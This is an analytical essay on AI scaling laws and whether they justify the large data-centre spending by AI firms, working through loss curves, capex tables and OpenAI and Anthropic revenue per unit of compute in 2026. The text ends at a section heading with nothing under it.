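# How AI scaling curves are used to justify capital spending, and whether commitments make firms slow to notice diminishing returns

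## What scaling laws measure, and how much is being spent on them

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that estimates a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of computing power and text used to train it. A group at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published the best-known set in January 2020. AI companies, cloud providers and investors now use these formulas, and looser claims based on them, to argue for spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. This raises the question of how far the experiments support that argument, and the harder question of whether firms that have already committed the money become slow to notice when each extra dollar buys less improvement.

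### Loss and compute

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example in which the model sees "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate", and the loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on it, and one that gives it a probability of one tenth scores 2.30, so lower is better. No model can reach zero on real text, because other words, such as "coffee", could also have come next, and no amount of computing removes that uncertainty.

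Compute is the arithmetic done to train or run a model. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text, so doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute. A developer pays for that training once. Running the finished model is a separate expense incurred with every question a user asks, as *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, and it grows with the length of the model's reasoning. Data-centre budgets pay for both, although the classic scaling laws cover only training.

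### The power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens and recorded the loss of each. On logarithmic axes the results fell close to straight lines, which is the signature of a power law. For compute the line is

L = (C₀/C)^a

where L is loss, C is training compute, C₀ is a fitted constant and the exponent a is about 0.05. The formula assumes ample data and a model of the best size for the budget.

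Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Doubling compute cuts it by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, about a million times, because (2^20)^0.05 = 2. The paper's constant can be used to calculate actual losses. Compute below is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day.

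| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Loss by the 2020 formula | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

The first drop takes nine extra petaflop-days, and the last, smaller one takes 9,000. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that because the relations are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". If the law holds, returns must diminish, as long as they are measured as the reduction in loss per extra unit of compute. If the law failed, new models would have a higher loss than the formula gives for their compute.

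The formula counts operations, though, not the money and electricity they require. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that each step down the curve needs disproportionately more operations, so progress at a tolerable cost depends on operations repeatedly getting cheaper. Lu cites a drop of more than 280-fold, between late 2022 and late 2024, in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. That figure covers only running models, however, and Lu finds no single rate of improvement for the whole field.

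Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, whereas the 2020 paper had put most new compute into size. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. Their formula also sets a floor on loss of 1.69, their estimate of the unpredictability of natural text, and adds one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows.

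Returns to compute look larger when they are measured against the loss above the floor of 1.69 instead of the total loss. The two fitted exponents combine into a compute exponent of about 0.15 for the loss above the floor, so ten times the compute closes some 30% of the remaining gap, and about ninety times closes half of it. At the scale of the 2020 experiments, this formula describes nearly the same curve as the one that gives an 11% cut in total loss for ten times the compute, even though 30% sounds far better.

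### Why a fitted curve is not a law of nature

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling relations to the ideal gas law. They had no theory to explain the relations but hoped someone would find one, just as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. Their constants also depend on the vocabulary and on how the software splits text into tokens. A 2026 textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence*, still cautions that the word "law" needs careful reading.

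Developers have already set budgets using a version of the scaling law that needed correcting. The 2020 advice was to use ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on a dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed it and built very large models. OpenAI's GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, while the much smaller Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference between their results and the 2020 results partly to a training setting that the earlier group had held fixed across runs, and noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) then partially reconstructed the 2022 data and disputed the fitted estimates and their confidence intervals. Through these revisions the downward trend held, but the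 exponents and the advice changed, and a small change in an exponent can greatly alter a long extrapolation.

The 2020 paper estimated that its own formula must fail at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of about 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Beyond that point, the recipe would supply too little data to reach the loss it predicted. The paper described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, from 2021, used about 6,700 petaflop-days. Anyone planning from the original curve in 2020 therefore had far less room than the paper suggested. The 2022 recipe removed the contradiction by calling for much more text.

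### Belief in scale before the data

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, argues that researchers believed in scaling before they had the data to test it. Neural networks, which include language models, had been marginal in AI research for decades. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 40% below that of its best conventional rivals. Its builders concluded that earlier networks had mostly been too small. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Sam Altman, another founder, has described the early belief that networks would keep improving with scale as "religious". OpenAI's researchers later checked that belief using data from the company's series of ever larger language models, and published the results in the 2020 paper.

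Altman's remark is a recollection made after the bet had paid off, and founders tend to remember conviction. Still, OpenAI was founded in 2015, so it cannot have taken its founding idea from a 2020 paper. The data confirmed a strategy already under way, which doesn't undermine the data but suggests that there were other reasons for the spending. MacKenzie names two motives, neither of which comes from the formula, for going further along a curve of diminishing returns. One is the sense that the best model will take most of the market, even if it leads by little. The other is the hope that small gains will suddenly add up to a change in kind.

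### Laws for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The 2020 and 2022 formulas describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Much of the progress since 2024 came from later stages. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models also work through many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the spread of these methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

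The laws for these stages are newer and much less settled. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve that rises towards a ceiling. When fitted to only the early part of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the curve closely predicted the rest. The ceiling differs between training methods, and a method that leads with little compute can be overtaken as compute grows. Even a predictable curve can flatten out well below the level planners assumed when they set the budget.

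Other studies reach partly different results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off, and early in training the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one on equal compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, and notes that there are few earlier studies. Some groups report that success rates saturate, while others report a loss that keeps falling as a power law. Lu sees no consensus in the field on the exact form of the scaling laws, either for post-training or for reasoning at run time.

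*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) relates the accuracy of run-time reasoning to the logarithm of the compute used, so each additional unit of compute again improves accuracy by less. Very long chains of reasoning can even lower accuracy as errors accumulate. Developers pay for this compute on every query, so they cannot spread its cost over all users as they can for a training run.

Pretraining progress sped up again in 2026. In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau, but the chart plots loss against dates, so it isn't a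 scaling law. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from spending more to move down the old curve and how much came from better methods that produced a new curve.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, instead interprets the drop as OpenAI catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but the test text was small and came from OpenAI's own code. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, still considers loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.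 His reservation, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

### The size of the spending

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as "betting" that computing power will remain important. The clearest single series on the size of that bet is in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which adds up the capital spending (capex) of five American firms from company filings and forecasts.

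| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The firms' total capital spending was flat until 2023, and the 2026 forecast is more than triple the 2024 figure. Spending in 2026 would equal 2.4% of American GDP, against about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the firms' figures are worldwide, their financial years and treatment of leases differ, and the totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. The growth since 2023 is a better guide to AI spending than the total itself.

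These five firms do most of the building. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre companies, CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, added about $38 billion in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity on a large scale. Wachter and Wachter base part of their 2027 estimate for Amazon on commitments by OpenAI to take 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips and by Anthropic to take 5. The big builders also rent. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. When a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud operators, buys computing services from a firm like CoreWeave, the payment counts as an operating expense rather than capex.

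Outside finance is most visible at Oracle, which in February 2026 announced a $50 billion financing programme for the next year's construction. Some Oracle customers also cover part of the cost by paying in advance or supplying their own chips, and Oracle's reported capex excludes these arrangements.

Wachter and Wachter then use the spending to infer future returns. They calculate that, if firms are maximising their value, spending on this scale makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its previous level. The spending is much weaker evidence of future returns where a firm spends because it has already promised to, or because stopping would mean admitting a mistake, rather than because of what it expects to earn.

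## The steps from a scaling curve to a revenue forecast

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, which customers don't pay for directly. To forecast a return on a data centre, an investor has to believe that more compute will keep lowering loss, that lower loss will make models more capable, that capable models will do useful work, that customers will pay for the work, and that the revenue will still cover the costs after rivals have cut their prices and the chips have aged. Researchers have tested the first of these five steps over many orders of magnitude, but there is much less evidence for the later ones. If each step had an 80% chance of holding through another tenfold increase in compute, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The 80% is illustrative, but with any figure below 100%, all five steps are less likely to hold than any one of them.

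### From loss to useful work

A simple model of how lower loss turns into right answers comes from Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Take a question whose answer runs to T tokens, and suppose one wrong token spoils the answer. Set aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, and call the rest L. The model gets a given token right with a probability of about e^−L, so it gets the whole answer right with a probability of e^−LT. For an answer of 100 tokens, repeated halving of L gives these results:

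| Removable loss per token | Chance of a right answer | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2% | |
| 0.02 | 14% | 12 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 23 |
| 0.005 | 61% | 24 |
| 0.0025 | 78% | 17 |
| 0.00125 | 88% | 10 |

Loss falls by the same proportion from each row to the next, yet the model looks useless at first, then improves quickly, then levels off. Fogelson and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this S-shape in real benchmark scores plotted against the logarithm of compute. The calculation is crude, since it treats tokens as independent and ignores a reasoning model's ability to catch its own mistakes. On the 2022 formula, each row takes about ninety times the compute of the row above, so nobody could have got far down the table without better methods as well.

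A flattening benchmark score is hard to interpret in an investment case. The score can't exceed 100%, so it must flatten, and whether that counts as diminishing returns depends on what the customer wants. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use the same models. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants it to be right within that interval. This engineer can't get a better result than 100%, so the difference between a very good model and a slightly better one eventually stops mattering. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer keeps gaining from bigger models.

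The paper then compares a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one that has a fixed budget and benefits only from the better chips and methods that everyone gets. It proves that on any measure with a ceiling, the gap between their models shrinks towards zero. On a measure without a ceiling, under fairly mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which hardly grows. A frontier developer can therefore charge a lasting premium to the second engineer but probably not to the first. Fogelson and colleagues note that makers of smaller, cheaper models with downloadable weights have often matched the expensive ones in less than a year. The share of the market that resembles each engineer is an empirical question, but revenue forecasts depend on unstated assumptions about it.

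There is less evidence about the step from capability to useful work. To measure it, someone would have to compare what people get done with and without the model, after subtracting the time they spend checking its output. Companies mostly offer examples. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, writes that engineers get through code faster and finance teams model scenarios more clearly, but she doesn't say by how much. The examples are plausible and probably true of many users, but an investor can't tell from them whether ten times the compute would produce twice the useful work or ten times as much.

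### What Altman's argument requires

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already tried to connect scaling to economic value in a short essay, *Three Observations* (2025). The first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The third is that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". Altman concludes from these that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

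The first observation has some support. If intelligence is defined as the negative logarithm of the loss, the power law implies that it rises with the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Ho and colleagues, who derived a single capability scale from many benchmarks and found that it correlated strongly with the logarithm of compute. But the observation describes diminishing returns. If a tenfold increase in resources produces a certain gain in intelligence, another gain of the same size requires a further tenfold increase.

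The investment case therefore depends on the third observation. Suppose the first step costs $100 million and produces $500 million of value. Each row below is a step that costs ten times as much as the previous one, and the columns show the value produced if it triples at each step, rises tenfold, or grows super-exponentially from a slow start (doubling, then rising fourfold, then eightfold, and so on).

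| Step | Cost, $bn | Value if it triples, $bn | Value if it rises tenfold, $bn | Value if its growth factor doubles each time, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.5 | 50 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 13.5 | 500 | 32 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 40.5 | 5,000 | 512 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 121.5 | 50,000 | 16,384 |

Value that triples at each step is growing exponentially, but it loses money from the third step onwards. It has to rise about tenfold at each step to keep pace with the cost. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed multiple, but in the last column it only breaks even at step 2, loses money at steps 3 to 5, and pays off at step 6, which costs $10 trillion, or about a third of American GDP. Whether the next step is worth buying therefore depends on the multiple at that step, even when growth is super-exponential.

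Economists would express this condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If value rises tenfold whenever resources rise tenfold, the elasticity is 1. If value only triples, it is 0.48, because 10^0.48 is about 3. Altman's case needs an elasticity of about 1 or more, but the essay contains no estimate of it.

Altman asks the reader to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then to imagine 1,000 of them, or 1 million. But a million copies cost about a million times as much to run as one, so copying gives an elasticity of at most 1, and less once customers run out of work worth handing over. A better argument for rapidly rising value is that usefulness has thresholds. An agent that finishes a job unattended can be worth far more than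 one that does nine-tenths of it and leaves a person to find the missing tenth. That seems right for some jobs, but it implies that value jumps at particular levels of reliability rather than following a smooth curve that an investor can extend.

Altman's second observation, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, further complicates the forecast. His example is the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. The tenfold rule would give a fall of only about 30-fold over a year and a half. Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use, and they plainly have. But if the price of a given service falls tenfold, customers must buy ten times as much of it to keep the seller's revenue the same. A buyer who can wait a year also gets today's capability for a tenth of the price, so falling prices are a good reason to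 expect wider use of AI but a weaker reason to pay to be first.

Altman's "socioeconomic value" includes what users gain beyond what they pay, which developers don't receive as revenue. If several developers sell similar models, most of the gain goes to customers because of competition. The data centres could therefore lose money even if all three of his observations are true.

### Friar's chart of compute and revenue

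Friar's January 2026 post uses fewer steps, comparing OpenAI's computing capacity directly with its revenue. The capacity figures are in gigawatts of electrical power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats them as end-of-year levels. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that recent revenue is scaled up to a full year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
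| Annualised revenue, $ billion | 2 | 6 | over 20 |
| Revenue per gigawatt, $ billion | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |

Friar writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Over the two years, compute grew 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold. The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is therefore ln 10 / ln 9.5, or about 1.02. At face value, this supports Altman's argument, since a tenfold increase in compute would go with a 10.5-fold increase in revenue.

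The second decimal place of the elasticity is not meaningful. If the 2023 figures are rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt and the nearest billion dollars, the true elasticity could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3. With each tenfold expansion in capacity, revenue per gigawatt would fall by more than a third at 0.8 and double at 1.3. The published figures are consistent with both values, which would lead a finance department to opposite conclusions.

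The larger problem is that the estimate can't separate compute from everything that grew alongside it, such as better models, new subscription plans and ChatGPT's fame, and more accurate figures wouldn't change that. When two series each grow at a steady rate, the elasticity between them is the ratio of their growth rates. OpenAI's compute and revenue both tripled every year from 2023 to 2025, so the elasticity comes out near 1. Anything else that tripled every year over that period would have tracked revenue equally well, even if it had nothing to do with sales. Isolating the effect of compute would require years or products in which compute grew and the other factors didn't, or the reverse, and three annual figures from one company don't provide that.

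Revenue may also drive compute, as Friar says. Her post describes a "flywheel" in which compute leads to better research and models, models lead to better products and wider adoption, adoption brings revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute". Friar adds that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". If the company buys capacity when sales look strong, compute will follow revenue even if an extra gigawatt brings in no additional customers. The flywheel includes the steps between compute and revenue that the chart leaves out, but Friar gives no figures for them.

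Still, there is a serious case for Friar's reading. The post's strongest causal claim is that more compute in those years would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. That is true of any company with more customers than it can serve. A simple model of revenue is the price of a unit of service times capacity or demand, whichever is smaller. During a shortage, each extra gigawatt adds revenue immediately, and the elasticity is close to 1. When capacity exceeds demand, the elasticity drops to zero until demand catches up.

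The AI industry was short of compute for at least part of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) describes an April note in which OpenAI called its early build-up of capacity a key advantage over Anthropic. The Edge Singapore quotes OpenAI's statement that "compute is now a product constraint" and reports that Anthropic had struggled at times to keep its services online as demand surged. OpenAI also cited an analyst's suggestion that a shortage of compute may have influenced Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model to selected partners. Because the note was a sales document, the outages are better evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic and Google were both renting capacity from SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, and companies don't usually pay a competitor for something they have in surplus.

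That makes Friar's claim believable for 2023 to 2025 and for early 2026. But the ratio of $10 billion per gigawatt may not hold for the next ten gigawatts, because the spending is meant to build enough capacity to end the shortage. Friar acknowledges in the post that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage.

A gigawatt is an odd unit for a revenue forecast because it measures electricity going in, and newer chips do more arithmetic with the same power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. If something similar happened at OpenAI, steady revenue per gigawatt would mean that revenue per unit of work delivered was falling quickly. The elasticity of revenue is about 1 when measured against gigawatts, but would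 be noticeably lower if calculated against work delivered from the same accounts.

### Testing the chart on 2026

Another tripling would have taken OpenAI to about 5.7 gigawatts and $60 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026. Annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, little changed from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

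That shortfall is smaller against the curve that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, published in January than against the company's own target, which assumed much faster growth. At the tripling rate, revenue would have grown from $20 billion to about $55 billion in eleven months. It reached $50 billion, which is about 9% lower but still 2.5 times the starting level. The internal target for November must have been around $62 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that in October the company was telling investors to expect $70 billion or more by the end of December. Reaching $70 billion from November's level would take a 40% rise in one month.

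The other axis is harder to check, because Friar's series stops at 2025 and only plans and estimates are available for 2026. According to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI said in the April note that it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and was planning for 30 by 2030. Quartz (2026) adds that the company expected to reach the low double digits within a year, or by spring 2027. Identified capacity isn't the same as running capacity, though. The software company MindStudio cites an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic each had roughly 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and would each have more than 5 by the end of the year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure, which would fit a tripling of capacity if the cost per gigawatt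 held steady.

If annualised revenue ends the year at the November level, these capacities give quite different verdicts on the chart:

| Capacity at end of 2026, gigawatts | Basis | Revenue per gigawatt, $ billion | Elasticity since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low end of Patel's estimate | 10.0 | 0.95 |
| 5.7 | Another tripling | 8.8 | 0.83 |
| 8 | Capacity OpenAI had identified by April | 6.3 | 0.64 |

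The relationship between capacity and revenue has barely changed if the lowest capacity figure is right. The highest figure, which probably overstates what was running, implies that the extra gigawatts brought in much less revenue than the earlier ones. Outsiders can't yet tell which figure is right, so they can neither confirm nor clearly reject the relationship in Friar's chart.

The two flat months are more informative than the annual total. A company adding 3 gigawatts or more in a year presumably added some in October and November, yet annualised revenue didn't move. Two months is a short time, and new capacity may be used for training before it earns anything. But the reported explanations don't involve a shortage of capacity. The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and one early tester quoted by Forlini preferred an Anthropic model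 for coding. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that insiders pointed to customers who hadn't increased their spending. If so, the step that failed was turning the model into work people would pay for, which Friar's chart leaves out.

On the Friday after the report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12%, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%, although a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before also hurt its shares. Investors in these suppliers seem to have reasoned that revenue drives compute, so a customer with disappointing sales will buy less capacity.

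Revenue growth was likely to slow somewhat whatever the state of the technology. Epoch AI considers it natural for an industry that triples or quadruples its revenue every year to slow to doubling, then to 50% growth, then to 20% or 30%, as products mature and most of the likely customers sign up. A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart will eventually be wrong for this reason alone, and cannot tell from the chart when that will happen.

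### How OpenAI counts its revenue

A test like this one is only as reliable as its revenue figure, and OpenAI's varied considerably in 2026. Annualised revenue has no standard definition. Landymore describes OpenAI's version as money from active subscriptions plus a projection, based on recent usage, of what other customers will spend over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

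News reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, near $70 billion in late September and close to $50 billion for the end of September. Dina reconstructs how these figures came to differ. The August figure still included OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models through the Azure cloud service, although OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. The $70 billion figure came from investors trying to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. One account traces it to a single investor's estimate, made after Friar said that annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. That is consistent with the arithmetic, since a little over $40 billion plus 70% is about $70 billion.

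If the 70% refers to OpenAI's own measure, which was near $50 billion at the end of September, then June's figure was about $29 billion. Annualised revenue would have grown by less than 50% in the first six months of 2026, by 70% in the next three, and not at all in the two after that. A successful product launch or a burst of business sales would explain this pattern more easily than OpenAI's data centre capacity, which also grows in steps but is unlikely to have followed the same path.

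The end of the Azure payments also affects the comparison with Friar's chart. The 2025 figure of over $20 billion presumably included them and the November 2026 figure presumably doesn't, so like-for-like growth was probably somewhat higher than headline growth. Nobody has published the size of the adjustment, which would have to be about $5 billion a year to put OpenAI back on the tripling curve at the end of November.

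### Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute

If compute determined revenue, companies selling similar models should earn similar revenue per dollar of compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that between July and September 2026 Anthropic paid just under $10 billion for computing and infrastructure, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). Anthropic therefore earned about $1.60 for each dollar of compute, while OpenAI, with about $50 billion each in revenue and compute spending, earned about $1.00.

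Most of that difference comes from bookkeeping. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

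| | Annualised revenue, $ billion | Compute spending, $ billion a year | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 65 (July) | close to 40 (third quarter) | 1.6 |
| OpenAI, its own method | about 50 (September) | about 50 (2026) | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic's method | about 70 (September) | about 50 (2026) | 1.4 |

Mismatched dates could explain the remaining gap. But OpenAI's spending presumably rose during the year, so its third-quarter rate was probably above $50 billion, which would widen the gap to perhaps $1.60 against $1.30. Anthropic does seem to earn more from its compute, but by about a fifth rather than the 60% in the raw figures. The investor's estimate behind the $70 billion is also the least reliable number in the table.

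Comparing the companies' revenue per gigawatt is no easier, because estimates of Anthropic's capacity differ. In the April note, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 3 to 4 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI agrees that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025. Patel estimates that the two are roughly level throughout. Anthropic would be earning at least $16 billion per gigawatt with 3 to 4 gigawatts, but $13 billion with 5, slightly less than OpenAI would earn per gigawatt from the same capacity under the same accounting method.

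The growth rates are stronger evidence against a fixed exchange rate between compute and revenue. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. It later estimated that their compute spending was growing fourfold and threefold a year, respectively. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of spending growth gives an elasticity of about 1.7 for Anthropic and 1.1 for OpenAI. The periods don't match exactly, so these figures are rough, but the difference is much too large for rounding to explain. Using only the two revenue trends, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. In April, OpenAI was telling investors that "compute is the ballgame". Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, although the difference in accounting may have brought the date forward.

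How much revenue a gigawatt of compute earns probably depends a great deal on who the customers are, which scaling laws don't account for. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay for what they use. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, many of them on a free service that uses compute and earns little so far. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December to put near-term revenue ahead of measures such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

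### From revenue to profit

Even a steady ratio of revenue to compute wouldn't guarantee a profit. If OpenAI's annualised revenue grew smoothly from $6 billion to $20 billion during 2025, the company took in about $12 billion over the year. Epoch AI's figures imply that it spent about $17 billion on compute. With an elasticity of 1, tripling that spending would also triple revenue, and the gap between them would grow from $5 billion to $15 billion. To close the gap, a company needs to either grow revenue faster than its compute bill or devote a smaller share of its compute to research and free users.

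OpenAI is still losing money. Landymore puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, which is more than its revenue of $12.5 billion a quarter (annualised, $50 billion). The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. A source told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, nearly three years' worth at that rate, but it plans to spend faster. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports the increase in its projected compute bill between February and July.

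Optimists reply that the cost of running models should be separated from the cost of developing them. In MindStudio's illustration, a lab spends $10 on capacity to serve customers, earns $50 from it, and puts the difference into training the next model. On this view the losses are an investment, and the lab could turn a profit whenever it chose to train less. That is true only while the lab can keep charging the same price for its current model. If rivals catch up within a year, the lab must train a new model just to keep its existing customers, and training becomes a running cost. The market in autumn 2026 looked more like this, as OpenAI's sales were flat while Google's newest model gained users and Amazon released its first open model, which early users liked.

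Anthropic reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Mills adds that the figure left out the cost of paying staff in shares, and that the quarter largely preceded a series of computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether the new capacity will earn as much per dollar as the old depends on whether the elasticity stays near 1.

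The last cost depends on how long the chips remain worth running. Suppose a data centre's chips cost $30 billion and bring in $8 billion a year after power, staff and repairs. If they last six years, they cost $5 billion a year and the owner makes $3 billion a year. If they last three, they cost $10 billion a year and the owner loses $2 billion a year. If Altman's second observation holds and the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, an old chip must deliver ten times as much of it each year, through better models and software, to keep earning the same amount. OpenAI rents most of its capacity, so the risk of a short life falls first on the companies that own the chips.

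## What investor decks and prospectuses say about scaling

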